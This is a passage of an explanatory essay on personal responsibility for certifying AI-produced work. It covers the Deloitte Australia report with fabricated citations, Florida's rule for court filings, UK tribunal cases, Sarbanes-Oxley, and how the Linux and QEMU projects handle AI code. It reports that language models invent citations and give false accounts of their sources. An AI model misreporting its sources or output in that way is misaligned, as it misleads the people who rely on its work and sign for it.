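# Signing for AI-produced work: personal responsibility and the right to refuse

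## What it means to sign for work an AI produced

A person who signs for AI-produced work certifies, under their own name, a figure, report or decision that an artificial intelligence system produced wholly or in part, and answers for it afterwards. That person is the signer, and the certification is a signed statement about the work that others are entitled to rely on. Signing for other people's work is older than AI. Executives certify company accounts and lawyers certify court filings, though other people have usually done much of the work. But a lawyer can ask a junior colleague where a case came from, and the colleague will generally know. A language model (the kind of AI system that generates text) may cite a case that doesn't exist and then give a false answer when asked where it came from.

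Deloitte Australia's 2025 report for the federal government is a useful first example because the government has since released much of the correspondence about it.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses software to automate penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and policy. It charged about A$440,000 (US$290,000) and delivered a 237-page final report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, was reading the report when he found a reference to a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside her field. *Deloitte was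 caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew at once that it was "hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

Rudge went to the press. He found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, and was most troubled by a quotation attributed to the judge in the Amato case, a 2019 challenge to "robo-debt", the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. A journalist pointed out, in a query that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations passed on to Deloitte, that the quoted words do not appear in the judge's orders, which have no paragraph 25 or 26. The report also misspelled the judge's name and three times gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration matter. These errors were in a report that was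 close to an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

Deloitte explained how it happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. After the review was finished and the documents were nearly ready to issue, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI outputs against source materials, and people did review these outputs, correcting some errors but missing others.

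People had looked at the work, but Deloitte was slow to find out what it had got wrong. On 22 August, the day the first press enquiry arrived, it assured the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in writing that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. The query about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report, came five days later. On 8 September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, wrote that nobody at Deloitte had told the department that AI caused the errors, and that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked for the last instalment of the fee back, which was A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the total.

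Deloitte paid the government a refund. Tadros and Karp (2025) noted in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version went onto the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' website on the Friday before a long weekend. Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review of that version, and the firm vouched for its findings and recommendations without change. Even so, the page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

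### Four things "responsible" can mean

Deloitte (2025) took responsibility "for the fact that appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton. It is hard to tell what kind of responsibility this means. A person can be responsible for a piece of work because it was their task, because they have to explain it, because they are legally liable for it, or because they deserve blame for what went wrong. All of these usually fall on the accountant when a sole accountant prepares a client's tax return, but in the Deloitte case they fell on different parties.

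The engagement team and the partner who led it were responsible for the task. Someone on the team had to prepare the citations, and someone had to review them.

People who had done neither did much of the explaining. Gorton wrote the apology. In December 2025 Natalie James, the head of the employment department, answered senators' questions about a document her department had paid Deloitte to write. She could tell them what Deloitte had told her. She believed the firm had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI output, but did not know how many.

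The firm was legally liable. The department's contract was with Deloitte, so Deloitte paid the refund, which the department had demanded and the two had agreed on. According to a footer on the letters, a scheme under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. The Department of Finance was also looking into whether Deloitte had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers. A breach could have meant further repayments, and the inquiry was still open in December.

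Blame is the least clear of the four. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story, cites an unnamed source who said the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the partnership. Nobody had named the partner publicly. A person deserves blame only if they knew about the danger, or should have known, and could have done something about it. An outsider cannot tell whether the partner knew that the team had run the citations through a chatbot, or whether anyone had told the partner that checking the footnotes was part of the job. Without those facts, an outsider cannot say whether it was fair for the partner to leave over the report. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. She may well be right, but that too is a claim about where the blame belongs, made without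 the facts needed to settle it.

People who design sign-off arrangements tend to conflate these senses. They give someone a task and assume that the person can therefore explain the result and will deserve the blame if it is wrong. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no one knew enough or controlled enough to deserve blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who is blamed despite having little control over an automated system.

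### Why institutions want a name

Despite these apparent reasons to hold only the firm to account, Rishniw's department evidently thought individuals should be accountable too. When the invented quotation was discovered, a deputy secretary wrote to her contact at Deloitte that she expected "your personal assurance" that the firm would correct the report and verify it before sending it back.

One reason to want a person to sign is that a person can be questioned and punished. A senator can ask a departmental head what she knew and when, and a professional body can take away a licence. An AI system has no licence, fee or career to lose. A user can ask it to account for its output, but the answer is just more output that nobody can hold the system to. *Don't trust AI or 'finfluencers' this tax time, ATO says* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian Taxation Office applies the same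 logic to ordinary taxpayers, who stay accountable for the accuracy of what they lodge, whether their advice came from a friend, a website or an AI tool.

A second reason is that someone who expects to answer for a document has a motive to check it before it goes out. A firm's liability is a weaker motive for the person formatting footnotes at the end of a long project, since the firm will pay and the individual may never hear of it. It is uncertain how far even personal sanctions change behaviour, and Deloitte's later record is not encouraging. In October 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) described fake references and wrong sums in the firm's report for the state of Western Australia on a plan to merge universities. Outsiders, whom Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) called "internet sleuths", had again found the errors. The state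 suspended Deloitte from most of its public contracts for three months and wanted the whole A$166,000 fee back, according to *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* on the aggregator HeadTopics. One recurrence in a firm that size doesn't prove that penalties fail, but it suggests that a partial refund and one partner's departure did not motivate everybody who needed a reason to check.

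The third reason concerns the reader. Eddie Senatore, a former Deloitte partner, said in Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) that reputation is paramount in accounting because clients cannot easily judge the quality of what they buy. They have to rely on signs of quality, such as signatures and footnotes, which is why Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy". A sign is useful only if it is harder to produce for bad work than for good. Language models have made it almost effortless to produce a respectable-looking footnote, so the signature matters more as a sign of quality, provided the signer has done something that the model could not do for them.

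How far readers can rely on a signature depends on the words above it. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), published a few weeks before the final report, Deloitte wrote, "We believe that the statements made in this report are accurate". This is a knowledge-qualified statement, which certifies that something is true as far as the signer knows, rather than that it is true. On the same page, Deloitte noted that it had not done the work under the standards of the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Both qualifications make the statement weaker than its title would lead a reader to expect.

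The public also cannot find out who gave the second assurance, in Deloitte's letter of 26 September reaffirming the findings. The letter has room for two signatures, but the department blacked out both names before releasing it.

### Looking, checking and saying no

The people at Deloitte who missed the false citations had reviewed the output, which means they read or inspected it, whether or not this could reveal its errors. Verification means checking the output against something independent of it that would probably expose an error. The employment department's files contain an example of each. On 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three were about page numbers. The list was fine for tidying up the formatting, which was her aim, but looking for broken links doesn't expose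 an invented book cited without a link. After the scandal, officials looked for each source outside the report and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required". They noted works that they were "unable to find". They also found a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and an accounting article whose two authors' names had been partly swapped.

Even verification catches only the kind of error it tests for. Deloitte cited the non-existent Crawford book in six footnotes, each with a different page range, then corrected all six to cite a single real chapter that Crawford co-wrote. Anyone can confirm in a library catalogue that the chapter exists, but a person has to read it alongside the report to tell whether it supports six separate passages. The team may have relied on the chapter from the start and the software garbled the reference, as Deloitte's account implies, but an outsider can't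 distinguish that from someone finding a source afterwards to fit the text.

A signer who checks the work and is unhappy with it needs a way to respond, and the possible responses differ in how much they stop.

An override is a decision by an authorised person to set an AI output aside and act differently. Since November 2025, assessors in Australian aged care have had to use a tool that sorts older people into funding classes from the data the assessors collect. An assessor who thought the class too low could not override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. When iTnews reported in 2026, the Senate had passed a bill to make such tools support professional judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not.

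Refusing to sign is milder, because the person declines to certify the work but doesn't prevent its use. On the afternoon of 22 August 2025, Deloitte sent the department a draft press statement for approval. Within fifteen minutes, an official replied that she was "not able to comment on or approve" it, because it rested on Deloitte's own assurance processes and assertions. She had no independent knowledge of whether the statement was true, so she declined to approve it, though Deloitte could still issue it. The same reasoning applies to AI-produced work, whether or not an AI wrote that statement.

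Stop-work authority is the power to halt an activity until a stated concern is settled. An official who held it in July 2025 and could not find one of the cited books could have kept the report off the website until Deloitte produced a copy.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone who sets up or judges a sign-off arrangement faces a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first is the wording of the certification, because it fixes what the signer must know. The next is the choice of a signer who could know it. The work must then be checked, and there will usually be some part that nobody can check and that needs separate treatment. The signer must be able to refuse, and someone must then settle the refusal. This could be done by a written direction, a recorded order from a superior to proceed anyway, by which the superior takes responsibility for the decision.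 If an error still gets through, someone has to decide who answers for it, and in which of the four senses. The organisation should also find out whether the arrangement catches errors, preferably before an outsider does.

A client or an employer can demand a signature from someone who has no means of knowing whether the work is right, and that signature will look the same as one from someone who knows. Anyone with a library catalogue could have checked the footnotes in the Deloitte report in an afternoon. But the AI tool that the department had approved was helping with something much harder, analysing the code of a welfare system, and no reader of the published report can repeat that analysis. Deloitte traced the errors it admitted to routine publishing tasks, and the code analysis may be sound. But a partner who signs for it needs some way to tell whether it is sound or merely reads well,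 and if there is no way to tell, honesty and care won't be enough.

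## Deciding what the signature asserts

A certification commits the signer only to what its words assert. A Deloitte partner who couldn't tell whether the code analysis was sound could still have signed a true statement about it without claiming it was right. For example, the statement could have said that two engineers compared a hundred of the tool's findings with the legislation by hand, or that the firm would redo the work for free if it proved wrong. Many certifications fail to distinguish between four different assertions.

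The most demanding assertion a signature can make is that the content is correct. To make it honestly, the signer must have verified each item, for example against a bank statement or a published judgment. The reader can then use the items without checking them again. If an item turns out to be wrong, the certification was false, however careful the signer was.

A signer can instead certify that they know of no error. Someone who has never opened the document can truthfully certify this, so the reader can safely conclude only that the signer isn't hiding a known problem. Drafters often try to fix this by adding words such as "after reasonable inquiry", which make the statement depend partly on what the signer did.

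The signer can instead certify that they followed a stated procedure. They need a record of the steps and must have taken those steps themselves or seen proof that someone else did. The reader may rely on the steps having happened but has to judge whether they were enough. Deloitte could truthfully have certified that its staff reviewed the citations.

Finally, a signer can accept responsibility for any error, whatever its cause. This is a promise about the future, so the signer needs no evidence about the content, but needs the authority and means to keep the promise. It gives the reader someone to hold accountable if things go wrong. An engineer's or architect's seal usually combines such a promise with a claim to have supervised the work.

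### Florida's rule for court filings

Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a document filed with a Florida court, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, has made several of these assertions at once. Under Rule 2.515(d)(2), the signer represents that they have read the document, that as far as they know and believe it has "good grounds", that its purpose is not delay, and that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

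The words about authorities are new. Several local circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their documents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced this "patchwork" with one statewide rule, and local courts may no longer impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

By signing, a lawyer asserts that they have read the document, which is a modest procedural step, and that to the best of their knowledge there are good grounds for it. The statement about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot made up has made a false representation even if they honestly believe the case is real, and their honesty matters only when the court decides on a sanction.

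The court did not explain why it left the qualification off, but an unqualified statement suits citations unusually well. A case either exists or it doesn't, and the signer can check in law reports compiled independently of the filing. A brief might cite thirty cases, few enough for the signer to look up every one, and two people who do so will get the same result.

Nobody can look up whether an argument has good grounds. In every contested case, lawyers sign opposing arguments, often after equally careful work. If Florida required each of them to state flatly that their argument was right, many of those statements would be false, and lawyers would soon treat the words as a formality. Company accounts include both facts that can be confirmed, such as how much cash the company has in the bank, and estimates that can't, such as how many of its customers will fail to pay next year.

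A claim about what a cited case decided falls somewhere between the two, and it isn't clear that Florida's rule covers it. *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a UK First-tier Tribunal tax decision of 8 January 2026, is a good test. Elden's accountants had filed a skeleton argument (a written outline of a party's case) that cited five real cases as authorities against striking out his appeal. Judge Allatt read two of them in full, nine and eleven pages long, and found that neither was about striking out. One concerned the admission of extra evidence in a VAT fraud appeal, and the other a costs application filed four working days late. A third, Hok, was about penalties for late payroll returns, but the skeleton argument said the tax authority in that case had applied for a strike-out. Allatt was confident that no human competent to summarise case law could have summarised Hok that way.

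If the accountants had filed the same document in Florida, the flat statement would have been false. On a narrow reading of "accurately cited", though, the only breach would have been two minor errors, the wrong year for Hok and, in one place, for a Supreme Court decision. The invented account of what the cases decided would fall under "good grounds", where the signer can plead honest belief. A court could read "accurately cited" more broadly, to cover what a filing cites a case for. It would have good reason to, since a real case with invented contents misleads a judge as badly as an invented case and takes longer to detect.

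The accountants' own assurance was closer to an acceptance of responsibility. Elden had not contributed to the skeleton they submitted in his name. When he asked them about it, they neither confirmed nor denied using AI, but said they stood by the document except where he contradicted it. The firm faced no consequences for this assurance until a judge read the cases. After reading a draft of the tribunal's decision, the accountants admitted using AI but at first still called the summaries accurate. In December they withdrew what they had written about Hok and one other case, saying a reviewer had swapped case names under time pressure. Allatt thought this explanation lacked "full coherence".

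Allatt asked for more specific wording for Elden's next skeleton argument. Elden can sign a statement of truth that he produced the document entirely himself, with or without AI, and personally checked every statement of fact, case summary and reference. Otherwise, the other people who contributed must sign statements confirming which items they checked. The full judgments must accompany the document, with direct quotations and paragraph numbers. If nobody lists a case summary among the items they checked, the tribunal can see that before it starts reading.

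### Company accounts

A large company's accounts, unlike a skeleton argument, are too much for one person to check. Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, therefore requires officers to certify mostly what they know and what they have set up. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign its annual and quarterly reports.

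Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They certify on the same basis that the financial statements "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results. The officers also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its records. They must have designed those controls so that material information is "made known to such officers by others within those entities", and evaluated whether the controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies.

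Suppose an AI system now reads the company's invoices, assigns each one to an account and drafts the explanation of why costs rose. The officers' knowledge was always second-hand, but it used to come from clerks who could explain an odd entry. An AI system's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the entry. Companies also rely on one person to record a transaction and another to check it. If the same system does both, a single misunderstanding can produce a wrong entry and a check that agrees with it. The officers could then honestly keep signing "based on my knowledge" while knowing less about the accounts each quarter.

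Defenders of the existing wording can reply that officers have always relied on controls they did not operate. No chief executive of a large company has looked at more than a small fraction of its accounting entries, and ordinary software has posted many of them for decades. Congress asked officers to build a system that would bring problems to their attention, to evaluate it and to disclose its weaknesses, not to vouch for each entry. They can do all three for an AI system as they would for a department of clerks.

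This is right as an account of the law, but it makes the certification only as reliable as the company's testing of the AI. Conventional software applies the same rule to every invoice, so an auditor who sees it handle one correctly, and confirms that nobody has altered the program, can infer a good deal about how it handles the rest. A language model may treat two nearly identical invoices differently, and its supplier may replace it halfway through the year, so last quarter's test results are less informative. The certification prescribed by the Securities and Exchange Commission already requires officers to state that the report discloses any change in the latest quarter that has materially affected, or is reasonably likely to materially affect, internal control over financial reporting. Handing the invoices to an AI system could well be such a change.

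An officer who knows that nobody has tested the new arrangement has a poor basis for signing, even if the certification is worded "based on my knowledge". In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a US federal appeals court rejected the idea that officers satisfy the certification rule by signing even if the certification is false.

### Witnesses, experts and lawyers in England and Wales

Litigants in Florida and company officers in the United States sign the same words whether or not anyone used AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, considered whether signers there should have to disclose AI use. The answer in its final report, published on 29 October 2026, depends on the document. The recommendations are not in force. The committee that writes the procedure rules has to consider them, and *AI In Court* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, suggested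 that changes might come in the following April's update.

The council recommended no declaration about AI for statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the council recommended instead that the rules make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for the document. In February the council had raised the alternative of requiring that lawyer to declare whether they had used AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026) describes a broad consensus among respondents that lawyers' existing duties, including the duty not to mislead the court, were enough. The technology-law publisher SCL notes that responsibility stays with the lawyer and does not pass to the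 AI supplier.

Under the Civil Justice Council's proposal, a witness of fact, who gives evidence about events they know of personally, would have to declare that AI "has not generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), this is meant to ensure that the evidence is in the witness's own words. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. The council is concerned with what the tool did to the evidence. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had already excused uses such as transcription and spell-checking.

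A witness may find this hard to sign honestly. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), another law firm's commentary, sets out the council's definitions. AI "generates" content if it produces or modifies it, even unintentionally, and "influences" content if it affects how someone selects, analyses, develops or evaluates it. The firm worries that "influence" could cover a lawyer's use of AI to analyse interview transcripts or put raw evidence in date order, and the witness may know nothing about either. The declaration is unqualified, so the witness needs the lawyers to keep records and explain what their software did. The council recommended that the rules identify which activities count as influence, which would help if the list is clear.

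Rereading the finished statement won't settle what the signature asserts. SCL gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to emphasise or make the causal claims stronger. The employee could check every fact, find no mistake, and still not know whether they would have told the story that way unaided.

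An early draft would be better evidence. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a High Court dispute between two brothers, one brother and another witness said they had written the first drafts of their statements themselves and used a "digital assistant" (ChatGPT) for grammar, spelling and presentation. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* (2026) reports that the court received no first drafts and gave the statements less weight.

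Expert witnesses would declare AI use only if it generated or influenced the substance of their report. They would then have to give enough information for the other side to test their method, including the name of the tool where necessary. In such a declaration, experts assert that they followed a procedure, so it is only as good as their description of that procedure. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a family case that Lewis Silkin describes, an expert told the court that she had used AI as an administrative tool and had reviewed, amended and verified everything. But she had used it more extensively, and the report still contained AI-generated remarks addressed to her, including one about which version would better withstand cross-examination. The court placed no significant weight on her evidence.

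The council wanted an unqualified certification of AI output only for translations. A professional human translator must certify that a translation is accurate, and the council recommended making clear that this applies to AI translations too. A translator can compare the output with the original line by line, and so can know whether the translation is accurate before signing.

### Whether the wording should mention AI

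Florida's court and the Civil Justice Council both rejected general AI declarations for advocacy, where the reader mainly wants to know whether the document is accurate. The case for technology-neutral wording is stronger there. An invented judgment does the same damage whether it comes from a careless trainee or a chatbot, and a rule about accuracy covers both. A rule about AI needs a definition of AI. According to Gowling WLG, respondents to the English consultation warned that parties would fight expensive side disputes over which tools the definition covered. The line also gets harder to draw as suppliers build AI into ordinary office software. A bare statement that a lawyer used AI gives the judge very little information, because most filings will include it if most lawyers use AI.

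Still, people conducting their own cases may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment, and a form that mentions AI might warn them when they most need it. Florida deals with this separately by leaving its courts free to educate and warn the people who use them. Disclosure can also help a reader who has already found a mistake. Allatt agreed "to some extent" that whether the accountants had used AI was not directly relevant, since the human who relies on AI is responsible for accuracy. But Allatt added that flaws in an AI-assisted document lead a reader to treat the rest with great caution, which takes time. The tribunal also treated the accountants' refusal to confirm or deny AI use as a failure to co-operate, and held it against Elden. So even a signer with no duty to volunteer that they used AI should be ready to answer when asked.

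The case for AI-specific wording is much stronger where the reader cares how the content was produced as well as whether it is correct. A witness could truthfully certify that a statement is accurate in every detail, yet it can still be worth less as evidence if the emphasis came from a chatbot. English law has an older, technology-neutral rule against coaching witnesses, and the Court of Appeal warned in *R v FGD* (2026), a criminal case, that the rule covers coaching by any means, including AI. The council's report treats AI that generates or influences a witness's evidence as analogous to coaching. The declaration would add a question that each witness has to answer before signing.

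### Where code comes from

Programmers who contribute to open-source software also certify origin. The Linux kernel project adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004, after a company called SCO had claimed that Linux contained code it owned. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify its origin, but not that the code works. They certify that they wrote at least part of the code and have the right to submit it, that it builds on earlier work that to the best of their knowledge has a suitable licence, or that they are passing on unmodified code from another person who certified the same.

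AI-generated code doesn't fit any of these well. The person who asked a model for a function may not have written any of it and usually can't tell which programs in the training data the function resembles. The model isn't a person who could have certified anything.

The Linux kernel project responded by requiring a human signature. By early 2026, its documentation included a rule that AI agents must not add the sign-off, because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate. The human submitter has to review all AI-generated code, ensure it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for it under their own name. A separate "Assisted-by" line identifies the AI tool.

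QEMU, a project that makes software for emulating computer hardware, requires the same certificate but decided in June 2025 to decline any contribution that it believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of their submissions. The project reasoned that contributors have to understand the copyright and licence status of their code, and that the law on AI output was too unsettled for them to do so. It invited proposals for exceptions and expected that the policy might change as the tools and the law developed.

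Both projects relied on a human signature, but they disagreed about whether a human could honestly give one for AI-generated code. Linux's policy ensures that there is someone to question, but that person won't learn the code's origin even by reviewing it carefully, since a reviewer may find a bug without noticing that a function closely follows one in a proprietary program. QEMU took the words of the certificate more literally. Its policy is hard to enforce, because maintainers often can't tell AI-generated code from a person's, and it rejects code that may be good. A project that considers the legal risk small can reasonably prefer Linux's approach, but its contributors should realise that, for the AI-generated parts, they are mostly accepting responsibility under words that were meant to certify origin.

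### Rewriting a vague certification

Imagine that a city council pays a contractor to repair its housing. The official who manages the contract uses an AI system to help her write the annual report on the contractor's work, and drafts this certification:

> I have reviewed this report, which was prepared with AI assistance, and confirm that it is accurate to the best of my knowledge.

"Reviewed" could mean a week's work or a quick read on the train. "Accurate" sounds like a flat statement until "to the best of my knowledge" takes it back. The mention of AI gives readers a reason to worry without telling them which parts to worry about. She could write this instead:

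> I compared every payment in section 2 with the council's ledger, and they match. I opened all 31 documents that the report cites and confirmed that each supports the sentence that cites it. For section 3, an AI system sorted 4,210 tenants' complaints into urgent and non-urgent. I read 200 of them, chosen at random, disagreed with the system about nine and corrected those. I have not read the other 4,010. The repair times in section 4 are the contractor's own figures, which nobody at the council has checked. The AI system drafted the forecast in section 5. I think its assumptions are reasonable, but I cannot confirm that the forecast is right. I answer to the housing committee for the whole report, including the parts I have not checked.

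The committee can now use the payments and citations without repeating her work. It can also estimate that around another 180 complaints are in the wrong group, assuming she would disagree with the system as often about the unread complaints as she did about the ones she read. That many errors may be tolerable for dripping taps but is alarming for gas leaks. The committee can also tell that her view of the forecast is an opinion.

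A signer could abuse this form by listing everything difficult as unchecked. Before she starts, the people who will rely on the report should decide which items she must vouch for without qualification. If the council pays the contractor a bonus for fast repairs, the committee shouldn't accept a report in which nobody has checked the repair times.

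## Choosing who signs

The council official in the last example signed the housing report because she had drafted it. She could vouch for the payments but not for the repair times, because the contractor kept the repair records. If the committee wants a signature for the repair times as well, it has to get her those records or find another signer.

### Five tests for a signer

Organisations would do better to choose a signer who is competent in the subject, has access to the inputs and records, has enough time, has the authority to change or withhold the work, and is free from pressure to approve it. They tend instead to choose by rank or pick whoever handled the document last.

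AI makes competence easier to fake. In Case 98-3, the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, considered a mailed advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to let engineers design anything by pointing and clicking. The advertisement said, "Never designed a highway before? No problem". The board held that an engineer with no experience of facilities design acted unethically by buying the disc and offering design services. A language model is far more capable than that CD-ROM, and the temptation is greater because its output looks professional. In 2025 NCEES, the council of US engineering and surveying boards, adopted the position that licensees must not use AI to practise outside their competence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (January 2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional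 Land Surveyors, passed the position on to licensees and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

A competent signer also needs access to the system's inputs and to the records that could show its output is wrong. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) tells licensees to keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs. Someone who receives only the finished drawing can't reconstruct these records.

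The easiest test to apply is whether the signer has time to check the work. The council's AI system sorted 4,210 complaints. At two minutes each, the official would need about 140 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them all. If the committee wants the report by Friday, the official can certify only a sample.

A signer needs authority over the work while it is being done, as well as the power to withhold a signature. North Carolina requires engineers and surveyors to have authority to review, change, reject or approve both work in progress and the final version, according to ethics training material from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). If a signer first sees the work when it is complete, a serious objection means starting again, which gives everyone involved a reason to judge it less serious.

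A signer whose bonus depends on delivery, or who has already told the committee that the contractor is doing well, has a reason not to report that the repair times look wrong. An organisation cannot remove all pressure on a signer, but it can avoid choosing the person who has the most to lose from a delay.

### Four candidates

The person who ran the AI usually knows things nobody else does. The council official knows which sections the system drafted, what data she gave it, and which of its earlier attempts she threw away. She also has the records to hand. She is likely to be weaker on authority and pressure, as she may be junior and will want people to accept her own work. Competence is less certain than it used to be, since an organisation may have given her the task because the AI allowed someone with less training to do it.

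A specialist reviewer, such as a building surveyor from another department, is better qualified to judge the work and has less stake in the report. But reviewers often see a document only once it is finished, and have a deadline and several other teams' documents to review. The surveyor might notice that a boiler could not have been replaced in the twenty minutes reported, but have no way to find out how long it took.

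The line manager can reassign staff or move a deadline, and probably understands the subject fairly well. But the deadline is usually the manager's own, so a manager who has promised the report for Friday has to break that promise to delay it.

A senior executive has the most authority. The director of housing can hold back the report, pay for an independent check of the repair times and demand the contractor's job records. But the director is the least likely to have read any of the complaints, and will learn about them from a summary that the official may have drafted with the same AI system.

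None of the four passes every test, but some failings are easier to fix than others. The director can quickly give the official a week, access to the contractor's records and permission to withhold the report, but can't quickly acquire ten years' experience of housing repairs. It is therefore generally better to start with the person who can know whether the work is right, then supply the time and authority they lack. The executive can sign a different statement, accepting responsibility for the report and for having given the official what she needed.

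Professions and regulators assign responsibility in different ways. US engineers and architects sign because they directed the work, while executives in UK finance are responsible for an area of the business. The EU's AI Act lists qualities that the person overseeing an AI system must have and lets the organisation choose the person.

### Engineers and architects

A licensed US engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". State law sets the exact requirement, but the NSPE's definition requires the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and to personally make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

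The society's Board of Ethical Review applied this to AI in Case 24-2, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had relied on a mentor to review draft reports. After the mentor retired, A used AI software to draft a report about a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at a site that A had observed for more than a year. A checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrasing, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

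The board accepted that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, but criticised A for uploading the client's confidential information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It held that A had not maintained responsible charge over the plans and had acted unethically by sealing them.

These findings don't obviously fit together. Engineer A reviewed both documents after the software had drafted them, and the NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires involvement in the design, not just a careful review afterward. The best explanation may be that the two tasks differ. Writing up known facts about a contaminant involves few engineering decisions, and A had chosen the source material and could check the facts. The layout of the plans consisted of engineering decisions, and the software had made many of them. The board compared using AI to directing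 an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it.

A finished plan doesn't show which alternatives the software rejected or what it assumed about the soil. An engineer who set the constraints will know some of this and can ask about the rest. A thorough independent check could still catch more errors than early involvement does, and a person who helped shape a design may be slower to see what is wrong with it. North Carolina's rule requires the engineer to be capable of answering questions relevant to the engineering decisions, so an employer could test a proposed signer by asking a few such questions before having them seal the plan.

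Architects work under a similar standard called "responsible control". In a survey about AI, the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which brings together the US licensing boards, described it as "ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions, together with the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. NCARB asked practitioners whether this definition adequately allows them to use AI, and whether AI will change the accountability that goes with it.

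NCARB issued its position statement on AI in September 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The statement came after a workshop that June for 150 members of licensing boards. In it, NCARB welcomed AI as a source of "labor-saving tools" but acknowledged "legitimate questions" about how it might alter an architect's responsibility, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. *NCARB releases statement on AI and the future of the architectural profession* (Niland, 2024) described the statement as a consensus opinion.

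Under NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, an architect may seal technical submissions prepared by the architect, by "persons" under the architect's responsible control, or, subject to a review, by another architect registered in the same jurisdiction. A language model is neither a person nor a registered architect, so an architect who seals its drawings must be claiming to have prepared them, with the model as a tool. That claim is reasonable if the architect made the design decisions and used software to draw them up, but much less so if the architect typed in the size of the plot and picked the most attractive of four generated designs.

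### Named executives in UK finance

Responsible charge suits a bridge or a building, which one engineer can follow from beginning to end. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications makes thousands of decisions a week, and nobody can follow each of them. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is in force for banks, insurers and most other financial firms, assigns areas of the business to named executives instead. (The "certification" in its name refers to a firm's yearly check that certain staff are fit for their jobs, and not to signing a piece of work.)

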